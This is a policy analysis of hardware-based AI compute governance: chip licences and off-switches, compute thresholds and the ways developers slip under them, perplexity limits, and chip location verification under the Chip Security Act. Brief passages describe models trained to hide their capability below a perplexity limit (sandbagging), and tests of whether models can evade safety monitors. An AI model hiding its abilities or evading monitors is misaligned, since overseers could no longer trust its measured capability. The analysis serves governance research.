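Licences could cover all use of a chip, or only large training runs. A regulator could also make renewal depend on attested evidence of what the chips did during the previous period. A developer that trained a model with the protected mode switched off couldn't produce that evidence, and would lose the use of its chips when the licence ran out.

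Petrie first proposed doing this through firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they can check their firmware, reject old versions, and store data where the owner can't change it. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have all three features. Ansari describes a related scheme in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. A developer with 100,000 such chips would then have the computing power of 1,000, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight years.

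### Off-switches spread across the chip

A firmware licence is checked by a single program, so anyone who defeats that program can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon instead. Each check is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a part the chip needs to work, such as an addition unit or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control.

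Every block has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it out. The regulator issues a licence by signing that number, the block checks the signature, and the allowance goes up. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. Because every request contains a new random number, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

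Petrie estimates that checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors will barely be enough once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Even if each block had to be three times as large, the total would be only 1.5%, so lack of space on the chip is unlikely to stop this design. But fitting thousands of extra circuits into the layout would make the chip harder to design, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

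The random numbers also create a security problem, because encrypted data looks random too and a thief could try to disguise stolen weights as licence requests. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. Each renewal for 100,000 chips would then send out 16 gigabytes, while the cable in the earlier example on theft could carry only one gigabyte a day. A site with strict limits on outgoing data would have to renew its licences less often or accept a weaker limit.

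### When the cryptography weakens

Petrie would build the regulator's public key into the circuit itself so that nobody can replace it with their own, but this also prevents the regulator from changing it. If someone finds a way to forge signatures, every chip with that design will accept forged licences for as long as the chip works. Attestation has the same problem, because a forger could produce signed reports for training that never happened. Ansari notes that a weakness in cryptography built into hardware can be fixed only by replacing the hardware.

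Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an extensively used and tested signature method. Petrie still lists broken cryptography as a possible attack, because a powerful enough quantum computer might work out the regulator's private key from the public one.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip. Some would use different signature methods, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the regulator also holds. An attacker who broke one method would unlock only the blocks that use it. This seems a sensible precaution, but it works only for chips built with the mixture.

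### Limits on linking chips

Chips could also enforce a limit on cluster size. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a frontier model requires very fast links between chips. If the chips encrypt everything they send, and only an approved group of chips has the keys, no other chip can join the run. A regulator can also use the list of approved chips to see how large the cluster is.

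A cruder version would allow fast links within a fixed group of chips and slow ones to the outside. Ansari describes one proposal to cap outside traffic at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 on an H100's fastest links. But developers are learning to train with much less communication. The computers training INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link at the proposed cap could carry about 2.3 terabytes, more than twice the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Such a cap may soon restrict very little, though it is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier.

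### Who decides what a chip may do

The same hardware can give a regulator very different amounts of power. Petrie and colleagues distinguish between chips that only prove what they have done, chips that apply a rule, and chips that need somebody's permission to work. They also describe a voluntary arrangement where an owner commits its chips to a rule for a fixed period and can't withdraw early.

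| Arrangement | What the chip does | Who can use it to stop one particular user |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Signs evidence of its work | Nobody |
| Voluntary commitment | Applies a rule that the owner chose, until a set date | Nobody |
| Common rule | Blocks any work that breaks a rule set for all users | Nobody, but whoever approves updates can change the rule |
| Discretionary licence | Stops unless an authority renews its permission | The authority |

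If chips only verify compliance, courts must punish violations, and a developer with one of the largest sites could finish training before a court acts. A common rule enforced by the chips would prevent the violation, but only if a program can apply the rule. With licences, officials can consider facts that no chip can detect, such as a failed audit or stolen weights, but they can also shut down a company for bad reasons.

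Guarantee processors meant to enforce a common rule could also give discretionary power to whoever signs their updates. The processors need updates to fix flaws, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working if its owner doesn't install one every three months or so. The signer could then stop all the chips by refusing to sign updates, or add a rule that forces chips to report on their users. The original proposal would have prevented this by permanently restricting future updates. Petrie and colleagues concluded that such restrictions probably aren't feasible in early versions, since engineers would have to define a "back door" precisely and get the permanent part of the firmware right the first time.

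Requiring more signatures to approve an update makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely. If seven governments hold keys and any five can approve an update, four governments can't impose a new rule on the other three. But any three can block every update, and the chips would stop after three months.

One solution is a baseline, a set of permitted uses that continue even after a licence or rule expires. It might include running clusters too small to be dangerous and running approved models with their safeguards in place. Most chips that serve customers could then run without a licence. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, such as approving a model that turns out to be dangerous.

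### Surveillance, back doors, abuse and lost sales

A company might reasonably fear that chips which record their own work will expose its secrets. To prevent this, the designs run the checks on the chip and release only the result. Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, for use only after an accident. These measures protect well against a curious regulator that follows the law, but less well against a government that changes the law, because the detailed records would already exist.

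Owners, and foreign governments in particular, will also suspect hidden back doors. Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design and let outsiders cut open randomly chosen chips to compare them with it. Installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result would also make it harder for one manufacturer to cheat, though more suppliers give saboteurs more places to interfere. A small new processor is easier to inspect than an entire NVIDIA GPU, so the objection about back doors is much stronger against schemes that rely on the manufacturer's own firmware.

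The most serious objection is that one party could shut down everyone else's AI. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve, because most of the control would lie with the few states that make chips, above all the United States. A thief who copied the keys used to issue licences could issue unlimited licences, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would permanently stop working. Petrie proposes splitting control of the keys among independent parties, keeping backups in several countries, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The enclosure's self-destruct mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

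According to Petrie and colleagues, hardware that only verifies compliance gives states no coercive power they didn't already have. This is true in that a government can already send inspectors or seize a data centre. But they also acknowledge that chips that enforce rules would let whoever sets the rules exert great power with very few resources, and the need for resources is one of the things that limits abuse now. This is a strong reason to start with verification alone, at least within a country whose courts can punish a developer.

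Chipmakers worry about losing sales, since customers will probably prefer a chip without an off-switch if they can buy one. O'Gara and colleagues reply that verifiable chips might reach more customers. The US government restricts exports because it can't see where chips end up or what they do, and a chip that could prove both might be allowed into more countries. O'Gara and colleagues admit that governments might need an extremely high level of confidence before relaxing existing restrictions, and think the chips are more likely to prevent new ones. A chipmaker that redesigned its products for that reason alone would be taking a risk. A law that applied to every seller in a market would remove the disadvantage there.

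### How long it would take

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear way to be built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation with the protection already on sale | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI work that meets a regulator's needs | Requires R&D |
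| FLOP counters built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking, built into chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The rating for attestation of AI work is based partly on the outdated belief that it covers only one GPU. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks go beyond that limit, but they don't solve the problem of an owner who attacks the hardware. At least one prototype related to the guarantee processor exists, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a device that measures a chip's power use in detail. It is still far from a sealed processor that controls everything a chip sends and receives.

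Chipmakers would then need years to build the new hardware and replace the old. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the chips, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough, according to Ansari. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for design and production, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful at the frontier. If chipmakers began in January 2027, these estimates would put the end of this process between autumn 2030 and the start of 2035. It would take longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly, because old chips would then remain a large share of the total.

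Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They suggest that it could be faster to use the network card, which handles a server's traffic with the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's racks, so another firm could in principle supply a card that also works as a guarantee processor. This card would have access to less information than a processor sealed in with the chip, and an attacker could disconnect it more easily.

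NVIDIA has improved attestation quickly because its customers want to protect their models and data. Few customers have a similar reason to pay for a FLOP counter or an off-switch, so chipmakers probably won't add them until a government requires it.

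## Which developers and training runs would a compute-based rule miss?

Even a chip that counted every FLOP would only help with training runs the law covers, on chips the regulator knows about. A compute threshold exempts small runs on the assumption that a model trained with little compute can't do much harm. This assumption weakens as developers learn to train better models with less compute and to improve models in ways that add little to their FLOP count.

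### How quickly a threshold ages

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much training methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

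If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute to get the same result, so the compute needed fell by almost half each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.5 × 10^25 in three years. This estimate is rough because Patel and Han used a millionth of the compute at the EU's threshold for their models and judged them on fairly easy tests.

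A compute-based rule may already miss some frontier models. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rule covering only models above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year, though the EU's lower threshold may still cover them. Outsiders had assumed that these models took far more compute, so a regulator relying on outside estimates would have misclassified them.

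Progress may also be speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, here on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

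Thresholds aren't necessarily going out of date seven times as fast now, because some of the improvement may come from larger training runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, attributes the change to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall could soon end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the change is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it. Two broader measures of ability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). But even at the slower rate that Patel and Han found, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than sixfold between revisions if a regulator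 revised its threshold every three years.

### Models built on other models

A company that downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, benefits from the original training without using any of that compute itself. It can then fine-tune the model on examples it chooses, or use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Ansari lists both among the ways around compute thresholds.

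Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a second company uses 1% of that, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, to teach it a dangerous skill. The total compute used to train the finished model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the second company's own run is only a fifth of that threshold. The run is also well below one third of the original model's compute, the level at which EU law would treat the company as a provider.

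A regulator could also count the compute used to train the original model, but the rule would then cover thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. Distillation is even harder to account for, because the new model may start from random weights and its training transcript shows only that it learned from text another model wrote. If the regulator added the other model's compute in every such case, it might also have to do so for any model trained on web pages that contain chatbot answers.

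Few proposals deal with this gap. Of the eight treaty plans compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, one would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, and another would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in about three days, so inspectors would have to watch quite small clusters to enforce the ban.

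Training after pretraining can improve a model a great deal. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's figures, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from having models reason before they answer.

### Spending more compute on each answer

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it gets more time. It can write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts so that the user can keep the best one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

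1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This is most useful when the user can easily recognise success, as with a program that either works or doesn't.

The extra compute doesn't count as training, and it is tiny compared with the compute used for training. A model does about two operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses 100 billion weights and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, 100 attempts take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one five-millionth of the EU's threshold.

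Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the shift towards reasoning during inference undermines laws that focus on the scale of pretraining. The argument relied partly on the idea that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which OpenAI's 2026 figures contradict. The gap in the law exists either way, because developers can now improve a model through both pretraining and inference, and a training threshold covers only pretraining.

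Regulators can partly fix this in the safety tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts. If testers allow one attempt and customers can afford 100, the signed test record will show a 5% success rate for a task that customers can almost always get the model to complete. A required test should specify how much compute the model may use, and that limit should rise as inference gets cheaper.

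### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also divide a training run between data centres, which creates a problem for record-keeping even if every site is known. If a developer splits a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally between four cloud companies, each company's records show only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the whole run is three times that amount. According to Ansari, software that identifies training from a data centre's records also becomes less accurate when several providers share the work.

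Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. They would not need to look at the customer's data or code. To catch the run in the example, the companies would also have to send their totals to a regulator that could recognise the same customer in all four sets of records. A customer using several shell companies would be harder to recognise, so the cloud companies would need to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

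Splitting a training run across distant sites slows it down, because the sites have to exchange results over slower links. But a developer that wanted to avoid attention might accept the delay even if it doubled the training time. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s in one place took 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. They would need 32 days if splitting them up wasted 10% of their work, and 58 days if it wasted half.

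Splitting a training run across several buildings doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer has to obtain, so a complete chip registry would still list them all. It mainly makes unregistered chips harder to find, because each building can be smaller.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold drops.

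Monitored chips are the easiest to control. If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power. Each chip is already under observation, so lowering the compute threshold makes monitoring more expensive but not impossible.

Tracking new chips should also remain feasible, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory might become practical if much simpler chips were enough to break the rules, but it would still be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre using its chips.

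Smaller hidden data centres are harder to recognise, mainly because they can use the same kind of cooling as ordinary businesses. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

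The table combines these descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run, again assuming that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical output.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Outward appearance | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
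| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can focus on sites with at least 10,000 chips. One of the eight treaty plans would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would also have to find sites with 1,000 chips, which look like thousands of other buildings.

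Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. This figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier's results are weak evidence about sites whose owners try to hide them. Such owners could disguise the cooling equipment and generate their own power, so that no electricity company had a record of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

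Investigators can also look through sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but if a tenth of the million were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

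If governments track every new chip, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the rules begin. The hidden chips would become outdated as the rest of the world bought better ones, but better training methods would let them do more. At the rate Patel and Han found, a hidden site with 10,000 chips that needs 289 days to train a certain model today would need only about 43 days three years from now, using the same chips.

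### How long the largest developers stay ahead

Better methods also help the developers with the most chips. These developers can apply each improvement at a larger scale, so they will usually reach a dangerous ability before anyone below the threshold does. A regulator watching them would then learn of the danger early, and the developers could help build defences before the ability spreads. If this is right, a compute threshold can be useful even when it can't stop that spread.

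The argument depends on how long the lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a common index. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had replaced it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

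Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, though short trends like these often change.

Three or four months is long enough to fix a known flaw in widely used software and send out an update, but much too short to develop a new vaccine or replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. The reply is therefore much more convincing for some cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

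The real lead may be longer because, as Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer shares the model with them or warns them what it can do, which a rule could require. The lag is in general ability, and open models may be closer to or further from the frontier in a particular dangerous skill.

The developers of the best open-weight models are fairly large, and a compute-based rule might well cover them if it applied in their countries. The regulator would have to act before release, because once the weights are public, people who have never trained a model can use and modify them, and a compute threshold won't affect most of those people.

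### Other ways to decide who is covered

California and New York already use both compute and annual revenue to decide which developers their rules cover. A regulator could also use a company's total available compute, which a chip registry would show. The rule would then cover a leading developer even if each of its models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Revenue is a worse measure of danger than total compute, because a new company with billions from investors may not have sold anything yet. Neither measure would catch a small group that modifies a downloaded model.

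A rule based on a model's measured abilities would be closer to what the regulator cares about, because it would cover an unusually efficient small model and leave out a large but harmless one. However, a model has to be trained before anyone can test it, and the developer may already be using it internally by the time the results arrive. A regulator would also probably still need compute or company size as a first filter for choosing which models to test.

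OpenAI has proposed something in between. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, then:

loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the correct token a 50% probability every time has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4.

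Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up would first require safeguards.

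The main advantage of a perplexity limit for a regulator is that, unlike a FLOP count, it wouldn't become outdated as training gets more efficient. A trusted machine could also measure perplexity on a fixed text and sign the result, as it would for any other required test.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss figures but objected to using loss alone as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as Faisal reports it, shows how much this omission matters. The comparison uses scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

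| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports the argument that a limit on pretraining would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could meanwhile keep looking for better pretraining methods to use when the limit rose.

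Pre-training perplexity doesn't account for later training, which is a good argument against using it alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he had already listed this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test text.

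Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. Developers want a high score on most tests, but a developer near the perplexity limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. For example, a model trained never to write the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give those tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this immediately, but catching subtler tricks might require reading the training code and data, or briefly retraining the model to bring out its hidden ability. They still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and other limits could follow.

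Kaplan would instead combine an index of a model's ability after all its training, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. A trusted machine could run the first two kinds of test, but measuring the speed of research requires access to a company's staff and internal records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A regulator that based its rules on a measure of research speed-up would need a legal right to see that evidence, even if the public could not.

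## How could the same minimum apply to developers in other countries?

A regulator's right to demand evidence from a developer mostly ends at the border. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells models in Europe and keep those models off the market, but it has little power over a developer that sells nothing there. That developer could train a model in a country with no rules and use it privately. A company that dislikes the rules at home can also move chips abroad, but it often doesn't need to, because it can rent a cluster in another country and control it over the internet.

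Governments can extend the minimum to other countries in two main ways. First, a country that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to those it exports. It can do this alone, but the conditions only work on buyers who have no good alternative. Second, states can agree on common rules and verify each other's compliance. Such an agreement could cover a country that makes its own chips, if its government consents.

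### Conditions on exported chips

The United States already attaches some conditions to AI chip exports. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an approval scheme for foreign buyers run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. To qualify, a buyer must be able to verify that its chips haven't left the country they were sold to. A government could use the same leverage to impose other conditions, such as a signed record of training compute or a safety test before release. So far, the US has focused on location because its main concern is smuggling to China.

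Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is about 2% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The true figure could be quite different, because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Court cases and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes.

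An exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Smuggled chips would also weaken a safety rule, because they wouldn't be on the inspectors' list. If a tenth of the 450,000 were as fast as H100s and ended up in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days.

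### How signal delay shows where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling to the chip and back. A reply within 1 millisecond therefore places the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. In practice the chip is nearer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. The slower speed in fibre alone cuts the limit to about 100 kilometres. A cautious regulator would still use 150 kilometres, since a smuggler could set up a radio link, which is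 faster than fibre.

This method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can't speed the signal up, and any delay only makes the chip seem further away. A busy network might make a chip that hasn't moved seem too far away, but the server can send many signals and use the fastest reply. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would have to wait at least 17 milliseconds for its reply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

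According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but a regulator needs well-placed servers to get useful results near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip's one-millisecond reply to a server there doesn't strictly prove that the chip is in Vietnam.

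The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then use the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the check for a chip in China. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of the hardware itself, and their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

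### What location checks can do

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with the alternatives, requiring each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal delay and physical inspections met all four requirements. GPS, video inspections, posting chips to an inspector and inventory software all failed on security, and some had other problems.

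The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every scenario, signal delay detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. They recommend using signal delay as the main method and sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious cases.

Even so, Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and doesn't expect any enforcement system to stop smuggling completely. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, but nobody knows how many smugglers this would deter. BIS would also have to follow up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

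### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and Huizenga gives the vote as 42 to 0 in *UNANIMOUS*.

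*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be an on-site audit, a signal-delay check or something else, and the department would decide which mechanisms to accept.

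The department would have the same year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or whenever they found signs of tampering. Reporting failed checks matters because the easiest way to defeat a location check is to disconnect the chip, and without a duty to report missing responses, a smuggled chip would look much like a broken one.

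The committee's text also provides for a study of stronger mechanisms, due within two years. The department could then take up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until December 2030. The original version, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed only 180 days for the basic checks.

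Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that the "periodic" audits in the text need not be random or unannounced. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can put the missing chips back or borrow others.

SIA (2026), the trade association of US chipmakers, said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. A letter signed by CCIA and other technology trade groups asked Congress to let government and industry engineers evaluate the methods together before requiring any of them.

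NVIDIA, a member of the chipmakers' association, apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one politician's memory of a conversation about a bill he supports, so it is weak evidence by itself.

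NVIDIA's later actions are better evidence. On 30 November 2026, it announced that customers outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Some form of tracking is therefore feasible, though this doesn't show that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

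The annual US defence bill, whose text negotiators released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control measures in the bill. As of 9 December, both houses still had to vote. The bill will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final deadlines may differ from those in the committee's text.

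### A chip in the right place can still break the rules

Suppose a company puts 100,000 H100s in an approved data centre in Malaysia. Over 29 days it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, runs no safety tests and leaves the weights on a poorly protected server. If every chip responded to every location check on time, the Chip Security Act would have worked as intended, but the regulator would still know nothing about the model.

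Location doesn't show who is using a chip either. A GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the American cloud industry gives Chinese models a platform to spread. The defence bill would address part of this problem by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. It would be better to attach a safety condition to a remote-access licence than to a location check, because the government has to know who the customer is.

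*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, shows how far the Act is from a common minimum. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, any physical change to the hardware for location checks, or anything for chips inside the United States. Meta's Prometheus and SpaceX's Colossus 2, two of the largest sites in the world, would be exempt because they are in the US.

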